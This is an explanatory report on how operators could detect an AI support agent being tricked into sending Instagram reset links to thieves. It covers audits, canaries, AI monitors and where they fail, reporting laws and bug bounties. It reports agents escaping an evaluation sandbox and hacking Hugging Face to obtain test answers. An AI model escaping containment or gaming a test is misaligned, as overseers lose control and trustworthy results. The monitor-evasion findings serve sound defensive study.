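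The record should also include dates. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US government services, require a service to record when a user adds or renews a way of logging in, and recommend storing the source of the request, such as a device identifier. An operator should also keep an account's old email addresses.

At 2 kilobytes per recovery, these records would take up about 7 gigabytes a year. Storing them would be cheap, but connecting five systems that different teams built may not be cheap. Mandiant recommends copying logs to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if logging stops unexpectedly. It also advises companies to test regularly whether their important systems produce the expected records.

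### Checking the rule outside the model

An *invariant check* is an automatic test of a condition that must hold for every action, whatever anyone has told the agent. For password resets, the condition could be that a link goes only to an address that belonged to the account before the conversation began. If the program that sends the email enforces this, an attacker can't get a link sent to a new address by persuading the agent.

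Meta already had a similar rule, but a bug kept it from working. An operator should therefore add a second check that reads the list of links sent and compares each address with the dated account history. This check should use separate code, because it adds little if it calls the same faulty function as the first.

This check could have raised an alarm on 17 April, within minutes of the first theft, or possibly earlier. Meta acknowledges that some of the people who got into the affected accounts may have been the rightful owners. An owner who gave the assistant a new address would have set off the alarm just as a thief would. If the bug was already present when Meta introduced the assistant in March, such an owner could have exposed it before anyone lost an account.

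An invariant check covers only the condition somebody wrote down. A thief who already controls the owner's registered mailbox would pass. The energy supplier whose agent pays compensation for rude phone calls cannot write a condition that establishes whether a call was rude, but it could cap the monthly total paid to any one customer or bank account.

### Attacking one's own accounts

A *canary account* is an account that the operator owns and watches, where any unexpected change signals a failure. Every hour, a script could ask the support assistant to send a canary's password reset link to an email address not registered to that account, then check that mailbox. If a link arrives, the operator has found the flaw without harming a customer.

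The script has to vary its wording, location and route into the support system, because a model may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. A trick that works on one attempt in ten has a 95% chance of working at least once in 29 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). Such a script could have found the Instagram bug on the day it went live if it had run after every software update and tried the faulty code path. It would miss any method its programmers hadn't thought of.

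An operator can also leave canaries alone and wait for thieves to find them. This works badly if thieves choose accounts at random. With 1,000 canaries among a billion accounts, 20,000 thefts would have about a 2% chance of hitting one. Thieves who want short usernames are more predictable. If the operator owned 100 of the 100,000 most desirable names, and thieves chose among those names at random, 3,500 thefts would have a 97% chance of including a canary, and the first 700 would have an even chance. The Instagram hackers took roughly 3,500 usernames, according to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw.

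NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) offers some support for canaries. It recommends monitoring with "deception technology" (decoys for attackers) and checking the decoys during an investigation, but gives no figures on how often they work. Mandiant recommends timing how long security staff take to detect a simulated attack. An operator could do this with canaries by not warning the staff.

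### Auditing finished recoveries

Random audits can find thefts by a method nobody has anticipated. Each day, the operator picks some completed recoveries, examines the records and asks the owner, through a contact address that was on file beforehand, whether they made the request. If a share *p* of recoveries are hijacks and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

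1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of recoveries are hijacks, checking 300 a day gives a 95% chance of finding at least one each day, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. If 0.1% are hijacks, the daily chance is 26%, and the chance of finding at least one reaches 95% after ten days, or 3,000 checks.

Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every hijack. If the records look normal and only 30% of owners reply, 300 messages a day produce 90 answers. If 1% of recoveries are hijacks, the daily chance of finding at least one then falls to 60%. If 0.1% are, it takes 34 days to reach a 95% chance. The operator could make up for this by contacting 1,000 owners a day, unless victims are less likely than others to reply.

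The table applies 300 full audits a day to the two Instagram rates. It includes a service with 100,000 recoveries a day because Meta hasn't published the real number.

| Recoveries a day | Thefts a day | Chance of finding one in a day | Days to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 240 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 78% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 240 | 51% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 14% | 20 |

It is simpler to plan audits by the fraction of recoveries they cover. If auditors check 300 out of 10,000 recoveries, each theft has a 3% chance of selection, so on average the 33rd victim is the first one they find. This average is the same whether the thieves take a day or a year to reach 33 people, and a prominent person's account is no more likely to be picked than anyone else's. A service that grows tenfold needs ten times as many audits to keep the average at 33.

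Auditors can also concentrate on risky cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 recoveries involve a new address, and all 50 thefts are among them. An auditor who samples only those 2,000 needs 119 checks for a 95% chance of finding a theft, compared with 598 when sampling from all recoveries. The operator should still sample some of the other recoveries, since the next group of thieves may not need a new address.

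### Asking the owner straight away

Account owners can also check recoveries if the service tells them about each one. NIST's identity guidelines require services to send a notice of every account recovery to all the email addresses and phone numbers stored for notices. Services must let users store at least two of these, and the notice must explain what to do if the owner didn't request the recovery. An article from IDPro, an association for people who manage digital identities, describes a service without this protection. Each year, the author got into the family's shareholding account by entering a relative's maiden name and a date of birth, and the service never notified the account holder.

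The most useful notice would have a button marked "this wasn't me". Tapping it should freeze the account and send the operator the recovery's ID number. It shouldn't give the account to whoever tapped it, because a thief may control the old mailbox.

Suppose half of victims can still read mail at their old address, a fifth of those open the notice within a day, and half of those tap the button. Then 5% of victims dispute the recovery on the first day, or two or three people if there are 50 thefts a day and 12 if there are 240. Some honest owners will also tap the button by mistake or because they have forgotten their own request. If one in 1,000 does, the operator gets about ten mistaken disputes a day. A program can check each dispute against the recovery record. In the Instagram case, a single check would have shown a link going to an address the account had never had, so Meta could have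 known about the misuse by 18 April.

Banks detect fraud in a similar way when they text customers about unusual card payments. NIST also intends its notices to help users detect fraud, but its guidelines set requirements and don't measure how many frauds the notices help detect. The 5% figure is therefore a guess that an operator should replace with results from its own canaries and customers.

### Connecting the complaints

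A desk that receives 5,000 complaints of account theft a week would struggle to notice 100 more. With the recovery numbers, a program can pick out complaints from people whose accounts the assistant recovered in the previous two weeks. If there are normally five of these complaints a day and 6% of victims complain, thieves who take 50 accounts a day would add three a day, and thieves who take 240 would add about 14.

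A *cumulative sum test* can detect such a shift, even a small one. Each day, the program updates a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + today's complaints − 6.5)

It raises an alarm when the total passes 10. At the normal rate of five complaints a day, the total keeps falling back to zero, and chance alone would cause an alarm only about once in two years. At eight complaints a day, the total rises by 1.5 a day on average and passes 10 after about a week. At 19 a day, the total passes 10 in a day or two. If Instagram's victims took three days to notice and complain, the alarm would have come between about 21 and 27 April.

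The program can also look for features these complaints share, such as a software version or the domain of the new email address. NIST's incident guidance recommends correlating information from several sources in this way and automatically creating tickets for certain alerts. It also recommends that companies give outsiders a way to report problems and take those reports seriously. An operator could feed these reports and social media complaints into the same system.

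This method has two weaknesses. An unrelated fault that locks people out of their accounts could lead many of them to report hacking and set off a false alarm. And if thieves take only five accounts a day, they add about one complaint every three days, which the test might not detect for months. Audits and disputes work better at the start of an attack because the operator can check each case individually.

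### Who can switch the agent off?

An alarm is of little use if nobody on duty is allowed to act on it. NIST advises companies to state in their incident policy which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down technology. The operator of a support agent should name someone who can stop it without calling a meeting, and a deputy for nights and weekends.

An hour's delay in stopping an attack can let thieves take hundreds of accounts. They took about 210 an hour over the last weekend of May if half of the Instagram takeovers happened then, and about 380 if nine in ten did. By contrast, mistakenly pausing account recoveries for an hour would delay roughly 400 people at a service that handles 10,000 a day. The person in charge could delay fewer people by blocking only resets that involve a new address.

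The off switch has to work on the operator's server, because removing a button from the app, as hackers claimed Meta did at first, wouldn't stop requests sent from a script. Staff should test the switch by turning the agent off and running the canary script.

NIST recognises that a company may want to keep watching an attacker to learn more before it responds. When an agent is stealing accounts, the operator should usually stop it first, because good records preserve most of the evidence and more people become victims every hour it continues.

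### When could Meta have known?

The table shows estimates of when each measure could have exposed the Instagram flaw. The estimates are based on the assumptions that thefts occurred at a steady rate of 50 or 240 a day from 17 April, the start date in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's register, and that Meta kept dated records of every address.

| Measure | Likely date of alarm | Victims by then | Main assumption |
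|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled attacks on canaries | The day the bug went live | 0 | The script tried the faulty code path |
| Second check on links sent | 17 April | About 1 | The check didn't share the faulty code |
| Notices with a dispute button | 17–18 April | Up to 100–480 | 5% of victims disputed within a day |
| 300 random audits a day | 17 April–6 May | 100–1,200 | Auditors recognised every theft they examined |
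| Test on linked complaints | 21–27 April | 550–1,200 | 6% of victims complained, after three days |

If Meta had shut down the tool on the day of the alarm, even the slowest of these measures would have prevented about 19,000 of the 20,225 possible takeovers. The estimates for audits and complaints are the least certain because they depend on how many recoveries Meta handles.

The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. If only a few thieves knew the method in April, the alarms from audits and disputes would have come later but after fewer victims, and an alarm based on complaints might not have come until the numbers grew in May. Tangermann relays evidence that people were already discussing the method months earlier. If they were also using it, the second check on links would have caught them then.

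The notices, the audits and the second check on links all depend on records of an account's previous addresses, so an operator that overwrites old addresses would weaken all three.

### Owners who have lost their old address

The rule about registered addresses would turn away some honest people, such as a graduate whose university has closed their email account. Unless the operator gives them another way in, the rule would lock them out of their own accounts along with any thieves. IDPro calls the trade-off between privacy, continued access and security an "iron triangle", and each owner has to decide how to balance the three.

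NIST's identity guidelines describe several alternatives. A user can save a recovery code when they open the account, register a second address, or name a trusted friend who will receive a code for them. A service that checked the user's identity at sign-up can check it again. These options help people who prepared, but many Instagram users presumably never gave the company an identity document or named a friend. A selfie is weaker evidence than it used to be, since attackers reportedly used AI to get past Instagram's selfie check.

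For everyone else, the operator can impose a waiting period and send notices to all the old addresses, so that a real owner has time to object. But the wait can keep honest users out of their accounts for more days than it saves them. Suppose 2,000 honest owners a day have lost their old address, and each must wait three days. Each day's requests then lead to a total of 6,000 days without an account. If there are 50 thefts a day, the wait lets real owners stop 60% of them, and recovering a stolen account takes three weeks, the wait saves only 630 days. At 240 thefts a day, it saves about 3,000.

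If 80% of those owners could prove who they are with their usual device, a recovery code or a friend's confirmation, only 400 would have to wait, losing 1,200 days in total. The waiting period would then take about twice as many days from owners as it saves them at 50 thefts a day, but less than half as many at 240. Counting days leaves out other harms, since a thief can also read private messages or defraud the owner's friends. It seems reasonable to make people wait only when they have no other evidence of who they are, and to lengthen the wait for accounts that thieves are likely to want.

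Exceptions shouldn't disable the invariant check. The operator can change the condition so that a recovery link may go to a new address only if a separate identity system has approved that particular recovery. The operator can then audit a much larger share of these exceptions than of ordinary recoveries.

### Could another AI do the watching?

An operator might prefer to have a second AI system look for anything suspicious. Recent studies suggest that this can help but works worst on small changes, such as a swapped email address.

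Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on records of agents' tool calls. The study measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random legitimate session, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used only metadata, such as the tool's name and the length of its response, scored 0.64. The best detector that used the content scored 0.975, but it falsely flagged 7% of legitimate sessions on one dataset and 27% on another. A content-based detector found just 37% of the 57 attacks that changed only the input to a tool. If that change was a swapped address, an operator who knew to check for it could catch it every time by comparing the address exactly with the intended one.

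Zavrak also found that a detector can look much better than it is when it is tested on tasks that were in its training data. This overlap raised the score from outline data from 0.64 to 0.90, apparently because the detector had learned to recognise the tasks. Operators should therefore test a detector on kinds of request that were absent from its training.

A language model could also read each conversation and judge whether it went well. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested this on simulated customer service, where agents sometimes claimed to have made a refund or booking that didn't exist. None of the five AI judges scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, and they tended to trust a confident closing message. A simple classifier based on word patterns found four to eight times as many false claims for the same number of flags. These agents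 were making mistakes rather than helping thieves, but the finding supports auditing the account database rather than the chat.

Advani's results also indirectly support asking the owner. False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani cautions that establishing the cause would require more settings of this kind.

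Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared 17 ways of monitoring agents, using about 6,200 mostly AI-written conversations. In attacks that hid instructions in a tool's output, a monitor that judged the agent's latest action scored 0.985, while one that judged the intent of the whole conversation scored 0.52. When users split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, monitors that judged actions raised their first alarm at the right stage in only 33–50% of cases, and most of their mistimed alarms came too early. Most of these monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent had refused to do anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues warn against treating the high scores as evidence that the monitors are ready to block real users.

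Monitors can be fast and need little computing power. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals as it processes each word or part of a word. When set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. It reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra graphics processor. But it was trained to recognise people who want help with cyberattacks, so it may miss a polite request to link a new email address. Companies that rent their model from a provider also usually can't read its internal signals.

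At a service that handles 10,000 account recoveries a day, even a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 honest users daily. The operator could use these alarms to choose which recoveries to audit, but it shouldn't lock people out because of a single alarm. A failed invariant check does justify blocking the request, because it shows that the operator's own rule has been broken.

### Privacy, cost and prevention

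Much of this monitoring can work without anyone reading private conversations. A program can compare addresses using only scrambled versions that match when the originals match. Staff may need to read the chat when they investigate a suspected theft. NIST advises companies to restrict access to incident records because they can contain sensitive information.

Notices create a privacy risk that is harder to remove. An old address may belong to a former partner or an employer, who would learn that the owner has just recovered the account and could use the dispute button to harass them. Owners should be able to remove an address from the notice list, but only after a delay and a final notice to that address. Otherwise, thieves could remove the owner's address to avoid detection. The delay and final notice won't protect an owner who urgently needs to hide a change from someone with access to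 the old mailbox, so the operator needs trained staff for such cases.

The cost of finding misuse early depends on the operator's size, but small companies have an advantage. An energy supplier that changes 100 customers' bank details a day can notify every one of them and audit every change rather than a sample. A company like Meta needs more automation but can spread the cost over many more users. Most of the labour is in following up cases. If 20 cases a day need 15 minutes each, they take five hours. There is little public evidence on what a complete system would cost, and Rao and colleagues report that practitioners have repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor AI systems after release.

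A more basic objection is that companies should prevent account theft rather than get better at noticing it. Willison's advice not to give a support bot this power would have prevented all of the Instagram thefts, and a working address comparison would have stopped the method too. Prevention should come first where an exact rule exists, but Mandiant's advice on long-running intrusions calls prevention "ideal" and preparation "mandatory." Meta had a rule and presumably believed that it worked, so it needed another way to find out that it didn't.

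Prevention and detection also overlap. A canary test checks whether prevention works, and the same comparison of addresses can either block a theft or show that another check has failed. Detection matters more where no exact rule exists, as with compensation for poor service.

### Counting every victim once

Companies usually report detection time in days, which can be misleading. Suppose one operator finds a flaw after three days, during which thieves take 5,000 accounts a day, and another finds a flaw after 40 days, during which thieves take five accounts a day. The first operator looks much quicker but has 15,000 victims, compared with 200 for the second. The number of people harmed before detection is a better measure, and it counts a celebrity the same as anyone else.

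| Measure | What the operator counts |
|---|---|
| Victims before recognition | Everyone harmed before somebody identified the common cause |
| Victims before containment | The same, up to the moment the misuse stopped |
| Days without an account | The total for theft victims and for honest owners whom the safeguards kept out |
| Victims found first by the operator | The share whom the operator contacted before they complained |
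| Miss rate | The share of hijacks that raised no alarm |
| False alarm rate | The share of legitimate recoveries that raised one |

The last two measures follow the definitions in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of AI monitors. An operator needs both because it could reach a miss rate of zero by flagging everyone. Counting the days without an account serves a similar purpose, since an operator could have no theft victims if it refused every recovery.

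An operator that never looks for victims could also report that it has none. If 3,000 random audits find no hijacks, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share of hijacks is below about 0.1%, assuming the auditors would have recognised one. At 10,000 recoveries a day, that still allows for up to about ten thefts a day. An operator that reports no known victims should therefore publish how many random audits it has done.

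Operators could also test whether fame affects how quickly they respond, without waiting for a real victim. They could set up canary accounts, some with 50 followers and others with 500,000, stage the same theft on each, and send identical complaints through the normal support channel. They could then compare how long the complaints take to reach an engineer.

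## Do reporting laws and outside researchers lead to earlier discovery?

Operators may be slow to pay for audits and canary accounts unless they are required to. Most of the laws that could apply to the Instagram takeovers require a company to tell regulators or victims about failures it has found, but few require it to do much to find them. Outside researchers can find flaws that an operator hasn't looked for, provided the operator lets them test its systems and reads their reports.

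### When the deadline starts

Maine's breach law, *Notice of Risk to Personal Data* (Maine Legislature, 2025), requires a company that "becomes aware" of a breach to investigate promptly and in good faith. If misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible, the company must notify affected residents within 30 days of becoming aware of the breach and identifying its scope. Neither duty applies until the company becomes aware of the breach, however many accounts thieves take.

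Meta met the deadline, notifying users 19 days after it discovered the breach, according to the dates it gave the Office of the Maine Attorney General. A user who lost an account on the first day waited 63 days for notice. No reporting deadline could have shortened the first 44 days, because Meta had not yet discovered the breach. If Maine had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, that user would still have waited 45 days.

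The same problem affects a business whose supplier holds its customer data. Maine requires the supplier to tell the business about a breach "immediately following discovery", so the duty begins only once the supplier discovers the breach. The fines are also small, at no more than $500 per violation, up to a maximum of $2,500 a day. A company that notified its users 100 days late would owe at most $250,000.

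Maine's law may not have covered the takeovers. The law generally defines "personal information" as a name together with an item such as a Social Security number, a bank card number or an account password. Such an item can be enough without the name if it would let a thief impersonate someone. Meta's letter to Nebraska lists birth dates, contact details and private messages among the data thieves could have reached, but none of these is on Maine's list. The thieves also didn't need to learn the old passwords, because they set new ones. The best argument for coverage is probably that a reset link is an "access code", which is on the list.

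Meta left the field for the kind of information acquired by the intruders blank on Maine's form, so it may have filed partly out of caution. Another operator could decide that it didn't have to report the same failure. The public would then not learn the start date or the total number of victims, which in Meta's case came from this form.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers more because it treats unauthorised access to any personal data as a breach. The theft of an account containing private messages would therefore qualify for users in the EU. The company must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Article 32 also creates a limited duty to look for failures, since it requires companies to protect personal data with measures suited to the risk and to test regularly whether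 those measures work. A regulator could argue that Meta's testing was inadequate because reset links went to unregistered addresses for six weeks.

The Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million under the GDPR over stolen access to Facebook accounts. teiss' *Irish DPC fines Meta €251m over 2018 data breach* describes how attackers used a bug in the "View As" feature in September 2018 to get into about 29 million accounts, 3 million of them in Europe. Facebook said at the time that it noticed a rise in activity that had begun on 14 September but didn't recognise an attack until 25 September. The regulator accepted that Meta then reported the breach "without undue delay", according to Mondaq's *Data protection enforcement in Ireland*, but found fault with the notification itself. About €240 million of the fine was for failing to build data protection into the product, and only €11 million was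 for faults in the notification and records.

Those amounts suggest that liability for unsafe design can give a company a much stronger reason to find flaws than a reporting deadline. But the regulator announced the fine in December 2024, more than six years after the breach. A manager deciding whether to pay for audits this year may give little weight to a penalty that far away.

### Do breach laws change what companies do?

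Research on breach disclosure laws has found small benefits, but it provides little evidence about whether the laws lead to earlier discovery. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used differences in when US states adopted these laws to estimate that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by about 6%. The reduction may have come from companies improving their security or from people protecting themselves after receiving a notice, for example by cancelling a card, and the estimate doesn't separate the two.

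Murciano-Goroff (2019) examined companies' behaviour more directly, testing whether firms subject to such laws ran newer web server software. Any improvement was modest. Newer software closes known security holes, but it wouldn't have helped Meta notice that its assistant was sending links to the wrong people. Neither study measured how long breaches went undiscovered, so the case that notification laws speed up discovery remains largely theoretical.

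In theory, reporting laws can also slow discovery. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn about laws that require companies to report what a risk assessment finds but set no minimum standard for the assessment. A company can then avoid reporting by skipping assessments or doing them badly.

Suppose an operator's agent has a flaw. If the operator finds and reports it, the legal costs and lost business come to $5 million. If it doesn't look, there is a probability *r* that somebody else exposes the flaw, at a cost of $20 million. On these figures, looking is cheaper only if:

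20*r* > 5, so *r* > 25%

An operator with few well-known customers might reasonably estimate *r* at less than 25%. If a regulator added a $30 million fine for each exposed flaw that basic tests would have found, not looking would cost 50*r*, and looking would be cheaper once *r* exceeded 10%. Surprise inspections could also raise *r*. The calculation leaves out the operator's own losses from the thefts, which can be a strong reason to look. An energy supplier that has to repay every stolen refund has more to gain from early discovery than a company whose users pay nothing for their accounts.

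Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum requirements for assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that companies don't suffer for finding problems. Anonymous reports would protect an operator's reputation, but victims would still need a direct notice, because they can't secure their accounts if they don't know which company had the fault.

### Would the new AI laws have applied?

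California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. The laws apply to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only deploys or builds on somebody else's model isn't a frontier developer. The energy supplier with the refund agent would therefore have no duties under these laws. Meta trains its own models, so it could be a frontier developer, but it still wouldn't have to report the takeovers.

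The deciding clause is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which is the same in all three laws. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an event has to fall into one of four categories:

- **Access to model weights**, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, if it leads to death or injury. The Instagram thieves never touched the weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk**, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The 20,225 takeovers would have had to cause more than $49,000 of damage each.
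- **Loss of control of a model**, if it causes death or injury. Nobody reported either.
- **Deception by a model against its developer**, if it gets around the developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In this case, the thieves did the deceiving.

A large loss isn't enough either, because the law also requires the model to have done something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight". The Binance theft of October 2026 cost more than $6 billion, but people planned and directed it, so it probably falls outside the definition.

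Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. According to a California State Assembly analysis, changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. A reasonable argument for this is that an office that received a report of every odd chatbot reply might miss serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena reply that companies could easily file more reports because the existing ones are so short, and that governments will already know about an event that kills 50 people.

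Arnold and Llerena apply the reporting laws to a case from July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, in an isolated computing environment. The agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected a breach, and OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report even this incident. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own because it is a technology company that monitors its own systems, which an Instagram user can't do.

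The laws also differ on when the deadline starts. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or from learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test alone. This test is better for victims because a company can't postpone the deadline by refusing to draw a conclusion. If the energy supplier's refunds came under such a law, the deadline might start when the tenth similar complaint arrived, rather than when an engineer compared all 60. But it wouldn't start at all if customers didn't complain and the supplier kept no useful records.

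All three laws let members of the public, including ordinary victims, report incidents, but state officials "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The reporting form covers the date of the incident and a short description, but not how the company found the incident or how long that took. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although New York will publish anonymised totals from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

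Of the three states, Illinois comes closest to requiring developers to look for security failures. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it follows its published plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how it identifies critical safety incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires such audits. A similar audit of support agents could be valuable, but auditors under this law have no reason to examine password resets.

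A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require no actual harm for three of its four categories of reportable incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Those three are unauthorised access to model weights, deception by a model and loss of control, so they wouldn't cover an agent that a thief has fooled. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they deploy a frontier system, which would make them look for problems earlier. But the proposal concerns threats to the state, which don't include most thefts of Instagram accounts.

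The EU AI Act contains the clearest duty to look for failures. Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part of the Act from those duties, so there is some doubt about when they start to apply.

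The start date doesn't affect the Instagram case, because helping people back into social media accounts isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that screens job applicants would count, but the energy supplier's refund agent probably wouldn't, since it changes customers' bank details and doesn't control the power supply.

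Meta might still have duties as the maker of a model, because the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, including data protection. Mass takeovers of European accounts could therefore qualify, but Meta would have a good argument that the fault lay in ordinary code outside the model.

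| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting | Would the takeovers qualify? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine breach law | In force | 30 days after the company is aware and knows the scope | Doubtful, though Meta filed | Definition of personal information |
| GDPR | In force | 72 hours after the company is aware | Yes, for users in the EU | Definition of a personal data breach |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | No | Definition of a critical safety incident |
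| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after a determination or a reasonable belief | No | The same definition |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | No | The same definition |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | At most 15 days after the provider is aware | No | List of high-risk uses |

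### How outside researchers find flaws first

A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately, give the company time to fix it and then publish their findings. Many set a deadline, often 90 days, because a company could otherwise leave the flaw unfixed for as long as nobody mentioned it publicly. A private report can also start a legal deadline if the company checks its logs and finds that thieves have already used the flaw, because it is then aware of a breach.

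Meta's bounty program had exposed faults in account recovery before. In 2019, the researcher Laxman Muthiyah received $30,000 for showing that an attacker could find Instagram's six-digit recovery codes by sending guesses from many internet addresses at once. In 2022, Meta paid another researcher $163,000 for a flaw in Facebook's recovery by phone number. The flaw let an attacker reset the password of an account without two-factor authentication, much as the support assistant later did. Meta reported no evidence that anyone had abused it.

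It is unclear whether the bounty's rules specifically covered the support assistant in spring 2026. When Meta extended the bounty to generative AI in 2023, it focused on problems such as models leaking their training data rather than chatbots producing bad answers. But a researcher could have reported the Instagram flaw without mentioning AI, as a way to get a reset link for somebody else's account. Meta had paid for such reports before, so it would probably have accepted this one.

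Researchers could also have tested the assistant on their own accounts without harming anyone. But Meta at first offered login help only to some users in the United States and Canada, so many researchers elsewhere might not have been able to try it. Money may have been another obstacle, since the hackers valued the usernames they had seized at more than half a million dollars, about three times the 2022 bounty.

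A bounty can work even if most people who find a flaw prefer to exploit it. If ten people find the flaw independently and each has a one in five chance of reporting it, the chance that the company gets at least one report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With two finders, it is 36%. Thieves who learn a method from each other on Telegram don't count as independent finders, so the company may never learn of a flaw that only one group knows about.

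### Legal protection and the limits of bounties

Testing somebody else's system can be legally risky. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. A tester who pretends to be a locked-out user may break the company's terms of service, even on their own account. Many companies therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take action against researchers who follow set rules.

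Longpre and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI companies should borrow more of this system from software security. They propose standard forms for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. They also want companies to run broad disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, and they call for shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it may affect. This infrastructure would be especially useful for agents. If 200 companies use the same supplier's support agent, a researcher who finds a flaw at one of them may not know which other companies to warn.

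Companies have practical reasons to keep the scope narrow. A language model's answers vary, so staff may be unable to reproduce a flaw. A trick that depends on wording may have no lasting fix. Open-ended programmes can also attract large numbers of worthless reports. If staff spent half an hour on each report and 2% were valid, each valid report would take 25 hours of work, or $2,500 at $100 an hour.

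A standard form makes some of this easier by requiring the exact steps, the number of attempts and how many of them worked. A company can also set the scope by what the agent did. It could exclude rude or false answers but accept any report in which an agent changed a record, moved money or sent a code to the wrong person. Staff can check such a result in the database even if they can't reproduce the conversation. For a company of Meta's size, $2,500 is little to pay for a report of a flaw that could expose thousands of accounts.

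A regional energy supplier may not be able to afford a bounty, and few researchers would test its refund agent without one. It can still publish an address for security reports, let customers run tests on their own accounts and promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. It also needs someone to read the reports, as the Thompson family's trouble reporting the FaceTime bug to Apple showed.
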